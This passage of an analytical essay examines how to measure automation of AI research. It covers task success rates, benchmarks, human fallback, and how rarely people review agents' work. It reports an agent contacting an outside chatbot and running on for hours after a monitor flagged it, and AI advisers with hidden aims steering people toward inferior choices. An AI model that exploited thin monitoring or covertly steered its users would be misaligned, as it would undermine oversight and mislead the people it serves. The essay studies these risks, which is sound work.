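The architecture statement in the table looks equally precise, but an agent that satisfied it would give the company much less of what it wants. The agent would find which of the designs it tried had the lowest error in a small model. This leaves open which design will work best in a model hundreds of times larger, which is what the company wants to know and is outside the domain. Extending the domain to include that question would require training several full-size models to compare them, and the purpose of small experiments is to avoid that expense.

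It would also be harder to see when AI research had left its stated domain. In the simplest case, two designs' results differ by too little to show which is better. Training involves chance, so even the same design trained twice will give slightly different errors. Suppose these errors typically vary by 0.01 (one standard deviation). Two equally good designs, each trained once, would then differ by 0.01 or more about half the time. Training each design eight times and comparing the averages would cut that to about one time in twenty, but would take eight times as much training. The ZGCM-1 team faced a gap of exactly 0.01 when they chose their form of attention. Whether that gap reflects a real difference depends on how much repeated runs would have varied.

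In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It could have, since the Coder would have done all the work, so its weakness was failing to notice that its evidence was no longer sufficient, which for a system with a stated domain means failing to detect that it has left that domain.

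Other exits would take longer to appear. A design might reach a lower error on short test text but turn out to be worse at using long documents. Or it might handle long documents so well that the company decided to build a different kind of product, and the original comparison would no longer matter.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) builds a test around this delay. It takes points in an agent's work where two directions were open, follows both to completion, and then asks a model to choose between them using only what was known at that point. In one example, from programming, clean code and hasty code pass the same tests at first, and the clean code's advantage appears only when later changes turn out to be easier. If the difference isn't visible when the agent chooses, an alarm that checks for trouble at that moment can't detect a bad choice.

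In mathematics, a good check can expose an error quickly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October 2026, a day after releasing a set of results from an internal model, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. By contrast, an error in the reasoning behind a model architecture might surface only after months of training.

An agent could get some warning by predicting each result before running the experiment, since a large surprise suggests that it no longer understands the conditions it is working in. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' predictions on 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that chance variation allows. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it commonly wrote down numerical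 predictions and when it would stop. A company could require both the predictions and the stopping conditions in its domain statement. This would catch surprising results, but not an expected result that later turns out to be irrelevant.

### Success rates by type of task

The most detailed figures on how agents perform in different parts of AI R&D come from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the September report. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October its agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

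The low figure is some evidence against the view that a clear test makes research easy to automate, because serving code is the category closest to the chip-code example and engineers can check much of it by running it. But the category is wider than speeding up single kernels and may include changes that affect many parts of a large system. Agents also finished a smaller share of longer tasks. In October, they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise could partly reflect people choosing tasks better.

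These figures measure success without human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) restates the 25% as agents "fail 75%" of such coding tasks, but some of that 75% may have succeeded after a person corrected the agent. In OpenAI's September figures, which used an earlier method, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention.

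A success rate also doesn't show how often an agent reports that it cannot do a task, which is the information a claim about its domain most needs. Two agents might each complete 79 of 100 monitoring tasks, but the first might report that it cannot cope with 20 of the remaining 21 and miss one fault, while the second reports only one and misses 20. Only the first behaves anything like a Level 3 system that asks a person to take over. Companies that publish success rates could also publish the share of failures that the agent itself reported. The two figures together would be a better guide to the agent's domain than the success rate alone.

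### Tasks with and without a clear check

TasteVal examines more closely how much a clear check helps. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and had at least two attempt each of eight problems, designing and interpreting experiments without AI help. They then measured how much chip time each model needed to match the best expert result on each problem. If the expert used 20 hours of chip time and the model used 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

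The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically matched the best expert in less than half the chip time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so it is evidently easier for them to reach an expert's result sooner than to go far beyond it.

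In these problems, the Researcher could see a reliable score after every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four of them, hiding the scoring method and the data used for intermediate scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

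With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt the messy versions, so their scores might have dropped too. Still, the size of the effect is a good reason to require every stated research domain to include the method of checking. A company that reported "designs experiments better than experts" without stating that method would omit a condition that may change scores by a factor of two.

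*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. Designing such tests is a routine part of AI R&D, and there is no set of correct answers to grade the designs against.

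One explanation is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can recognise success, as in coding and mathematics. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. TasteVal is better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing, because the older and newer models lost a similar proportion of their multipliers when they no longer had the score. If that pattern held more widely, AI's performance on open-ended research would lag by a fairly constant factor and could still improve quickly.

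TasteVal deliberately leaves out the choice of problems, so none of this covers it. Its problems fit on one chip, and their scores usually take less than ten minutes to compute. In the terms of the draft domain, it shows strong performance on work that takes little compute, is reversible and well-checked, and stays close to the existing literature. That is a real and useful domain, but the architecture decision lies mostly outside it.

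### A yardstick that moves

Level 5 compares a car with a typically skilled driver. The comparison is imprecise in borderline cases but fairly stable, since human eyesight and the rules of the road will be much the same in ten years. The equivalent level for research would require a system to do whatever a typically skilled AI researcher can do.

The word "typically" is hard to apply to AI research. One ordinary driver can manage nearly every public road, so a car that matches that driver can go nearly everywhere. But no single researcher can do everything an AI company does, from writing kernels to choosing training data. A system that matched a typical researcher in one specialty would leave most of the work undone, and one that matched the best specialist in every field would be far more capable than any person. TasteVal's standard, the best of at least two experts on each problem, falls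 between these two.

Anyone setting a yardstick also has to specify which tools the person may use. J3016 assumes an ordinary car, but an AI researcher's ordinary equipment now includes AI agents. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at list prices. If the researcher may use agents, the yardstick becomes harder to meet with every new model, and the system has to match a person who is working with a copy of it. If the researcher may not use them, as in TasteVal, the yardstick reflects a way of working that is disappearing.

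The tasks that make up AI research change along with the tools. Suppose AI research consisted of 100 tasks in 2023 and AI has since taken over 90 of them. Researchers now spend their time on the other 10 and on 40 new ones, such as checking agents' logs and choosing among hundreds of possible experiments. AI has then automated 90% of the 2023 tasks, but only 64% of the current total of 140. If it took over the last 10 old tasks, a company could truthfully announce that it had automated all of its 2023 research, even though the new tasks kept its staff just as busy as before.

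In its September report, OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. This shift could distort published measurements of automation. Anthropic's index of AI-led work, for example, weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI. Unless the company keeps those weights fixed, the reported share of AI-led work could stay flat while automation advances.

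Job titles are even less precise measures. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is more useful than the title because it specifies the type and length of the work and who directs it. The planned researcher would also work under human supervision, so reaching that goal would not require AL5.

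The new tasks might keep people employed indefinitely. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of machine-learning researchers that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put them all out of work, although their jobs would change radically. If people do keep finding new work, AI would keep falling short of a standard based on whatever researchers do at the time. But AI could also take over the new tasks as fast as they appear. One OpenAI researcher, quoted by The Rundown AI, had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

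Fixing the tasks and the standard of performance at a stated date would solve much of this. A company could claim to have automated every task on Epoch AI's list of June 2026, to the standard of the specialists who did each task at that time without AI. Others could test that claim, and its meaning would not change. But each year it would be a poorer guide to the work that remained, so somebody would have to issue new lists while still measuring against the old ones, as statisticians do when they update the basket of goods behind a price index.

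## Whether people can act as the fallback for automated research

Even a research agent with a well-defined task and a written domain will sometimes meet a problem it cannot handle. When an automated car meets one, either a person takes over (Level 3) or the car stops safely by itself (Level 4). It is less clear whether people could take over in AI R&D, because research is much easier to pause than a moving car, but its mistakes are much harder to see.

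### Fallback in a training run

Suppose an agent is looking after a three-week training run. On the ninth day the model's prediction error jumps, and the agent cannot find the cause. The fallback terms in J3016 have rough equivalents here:

- A *request to intervene* would be a message that the agent has stopped and needs an engineer.
- A *fallback-ready user* would be a researcher able to resume the work. This takes more than being at a desk. The researcher needs permission to change the run, a record of what the agent has tried, and enough understanding to choose a repair.
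- A *minimal risk condition* would be a state in which nothing gets worse while people think. For the training run, that means pausing it and keeping a copy saved before the jump. For code, it means going back to the last version that someone checked. For a finding, it means withholding it from other teams until someone has repeated the experiment.

Agents also ask many questions that are not requests to intervene in this sense. An agent that has paused the run can wait all weekend for an answer, much as a Level 4 car stays safe if its passenger sleeps through an alert. The agent needs a prompt answer only if the run is continuing with bad data while it waits.

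### Why research may be easier to hand over

A driver who takes over on a motorway has only seconds to find out what is around the car. An engineer who takes over a paused training run has time to read the log, consult a colleague and try a repair on a copy, so the saved version is still there if the repair fails.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Both response times would be far too slow for a car, but here the delay mainly wasted computing time. Claude also did most of the repair, so the person's role was to notice the problem and hand it over.

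People can check some results without reading how an agent reached them. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reading the text those agents produced would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years full-time. But a computer verified the proof. People still had to make sure it had verified the right statement, which is far less work than reading all the text.

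Pausing costs money, though. If a cluster costs $20,000 an hour, waiting twelve hours for the right engineer costs $240,000, so a company may prefer to let the agent continue. Pausing also can't undo anything the agent has already done outside the company.

### Why it may be harder

A Level 3 user relies on an alarm, or a fault as obvious as a burst tyre, to know when to take over. Many research errors trigger no alarm and are hard to notice. Suppose an agent preparing data accidentally lets some test questions into the training set. The model's scores go up, which looks like success. Two other teams copy the training recipe, and a third uses the resulting models to generate more data. When somebody finds the leak a month later, pausing the original project does almost nothing to contain the error, because it has already spread to three other projects.

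A minimal risk condition for research, unlike stopping a car on the hard shoulder, therefore requires a record of which later work used each result, so that people can find and withdraw all of that work.

Agents also produce work much faster than people can read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions, which employees start and direct, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. These figures exclude agents that run without anyone directing them (腾讯科技, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*).

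The study also estimated that employees in engineering and research would need 424 hours, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote in a week (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). That is more than six million words, and a week has only 168 hours. Much of the text is presumably not worth reading, but an engineer who reads a tenth of it has to choose which tenth, usually with the help of a summary by another agent.

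A researcher who takes over may not understand the work they are taking over. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators who seldom controlled the process themselves. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. An engineer who can stop the agents but doesn't know what they are doing meets only part of that definition.

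The supply of people who could take over may also shrink. Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025, and that share later fell to 9%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. If researchers learn to diagnose failures by doing routine work, hiring fewer juniors would take years to affect the fallback.

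According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, Anthropic's engineers deleted or reverted code written by agents about as often as code written by people. This suggests that agents' code doesn't have unusually many visible faults, which counts against the more pessimistic version of this case. The finding is weak evidence about problems like the leaked test questions, because people revert only the mistakes they notice.

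### How much agent work people review

At Anthropic and OpenAI, automated monitors check records of what agents do and flag anything suspicious. People then look at a small selection of the flagged records. Pistillo and colleagues used the companies' own reports to calculate how small that selection is.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then review about 50 a week, or one in every one to two million of the total. A report from March 2026 implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of OpenAI's internal coding agents went to a person for review.

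These rates cover only dedicated safety review. They don't count an engineer reading an agent's code before using it, or a researcher checking a surprising graph. Pistillo and colleagues explain this in the body of their report, but in the summary they say only that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. Anthropic's figures also come only from its most-used internal platform.

A low rate of human review would be enough if the monitors caught every serious problem and the 50 transcripts included all of them. Checking this would require knowing how many problems got through, which the rates don't measure. Neither company has published a test of its human reviewers.

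There is slightly better evidence on how well automated review works on code. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public chatbot site. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer adds something, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

Speed of response matters as well as coverage. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Although the review began quickly, the agent could keep working in the meantime, whereas a paused agent could have waited days without harm.

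A company could pause every agent that its monitors flagged until a person reviewed it. At Anthropic's reported pace of 50 reviews a week, though, clearing one week's 100,000 flags would take 38 years. People could work faster in an emergency, and most flags are probably false alarms, but with a gap this large, pausing could be routine only if AI systems cleared nearly all the flags.

### What the waiting time shows

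The 80% figure for the time Claude spends waiting for people also comes from the study by Wilmers and colleagues, and it covers only interactive sessions. One employee, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

This initially seems encouraging for human fallback, since agents evidently do stop and ask. While they wait, most are probably in something close to a minimal risk condition, with half-finished code that affects nobody. In that case, waiting slows the company's work without making it less safe. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters much to the business.

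But the 80% figure doesn't distinguish an agent that was stuck from one that had finished a step and was waiting for its next instruction. It also doesn't measure how carefully people answered, or how often an agent should have stopped and didn't. For example, an agent that confidently continued with the leaked test questions would have lowered the share of time spent waiting.

The agents also seem to be poor at ranking their requests by urgency. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children, where one who wants a juice box opened sounds just as alarmed as one who is bleeding. A Level 3 car makes few requests of its one driver, but a researcher with twenty agents may get a hundred a day and has to find the serious one.

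In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task had been falling steadily for a year. The simplest explanation is that the models were getting better, but busier staff who noticed less would produce the same trend. In either case, people get less practice at taking over.

A person who steps in also may not help. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judge, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither set is a fair sample of research, but the second suggests that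 people's judgement was still useful in early 2026.

### Whose judgement the person supplies

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume that when an agent hands a decision to an expert, the expert makes it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

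Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, so the agent's randomly assigned preference shifted the choice by 72 percentage points. People who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

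Few participants seemed aware of the agent's influence. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Because a coin flip set the agent's preferences, the trial is strong evidence that the agent caused the choices. It is weaker evidence about dangerous mistakes, because both options were always defensible and a busy analyst lost little by going along with the agent. The effect on the final recommendation, where more was at stake, was only 17 points and could have been chance (*p* = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so it is a slightly weaker safeguard than a plan registered beforehand.

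An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, published in September, used options that really were worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people consulted an AI adviser about choices such as buying a fitness tracker. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option raised the odds of people preferring it roughly five- to eightfold, and most people still called them helpful. The participants were members of the public making consumer and personal decisions, and the advisers were free to mislead them. Together, the two experiments make it hard to assume that requiring an expert's approval would stop a bad proposal from a persuasive agent, though neither tested exactly that.

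The farming trial also found that analyses done without AI had serious flaws 55% of the time and took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 6% and 65 minutes with AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). If the two groups were comparable, removing the agent and leaving the expert to continue alone would have been a poor fallback. A better one might keep the agent but change how it presents a decision. IT之家 reports that the research team suggested having the agent give the best case for both options or ask for the person's view before offering its own.

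### Watching, taking over and stopping safely

A scale for research would need to separate three kinds of work by what safety depends on. For each kind, the table gives the nearest driving level, an example, and a test a company could run.

| | A person must watch | A person must be ready to take over | The work can stop safely by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| What safety depends on | The person notices errors as they happen | The agent calls for help in time, and the person can resume the work | The agent, or software around it, detects trouble and returns to a safe state |
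| Nearest driving level | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Example | Choosing training data when no test would reveal a bad choice | Repairing a live service that users depend on | Speeding up chip code while keeping the old version |
| A test | Plant errors and count how many people catch | Time how long a researcher needs to resume an unfamiliar job | Cause faults and count how often the work reaches the safe state |

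Research needs a person on standby in fewer cases than driving does. A Level 3 car has to keep moving while it waits for its driver to take over, but most research agents can stop before asking for help. If stopping is enough to keep things safe, the system doesn't need a human fallback, even if the work makes no further progress until a person arrives. Somebody has to be ready to take over only for work that gets worse when left alone, such as a failing service or a faulty result that other teams are already using.

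Epoch AI's ratings don't determine which column a task belongs in. At AL4 a person supervises and approves, which points to the left-hand column, but an AL4 agent rewriting chip code could stop safely without a person present if a good test checked its changes. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND discussed this kind of question in an October 2026 paper on automated AI R&D. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the RAND paper treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. Pistillo and colleagues also draw on the paper in their proposal to track the resources that agents can use without approval. An agent that can alter the next model's training data needs far more oversight than an equally autonomous one confined to a test machine.

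Most of Anthropic's research is nominally in the left-hand column, because it was at AL3 or AL4 in August and a person was supposed to direct or supervise it. But people can't closely watch most of it when their agents write 424 hours' worth of reading a week. The safety monitoring of agents is nearer the middle column, since people respond to alerts, though they see very few of them. Some well-tested engineering work probably already belongs in the right-hand column, although neither company has published how much.

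Senior staff at both companies still make the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not said which ones.

J3016 would class all the supervised work by its design, just as it still counts someone who has stopped watching the road as the driver. A research scale that did the same could count work as supervised when nobody was paying attention. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring supervision by planting flaws in agents' work, and flawed proposals among the decisions that agents send for approval, then counting how many of them people catch. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests probably overstate how well people normally review, since people who suspect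 a test pay more attention, so a poor score would be more informative than a good one.
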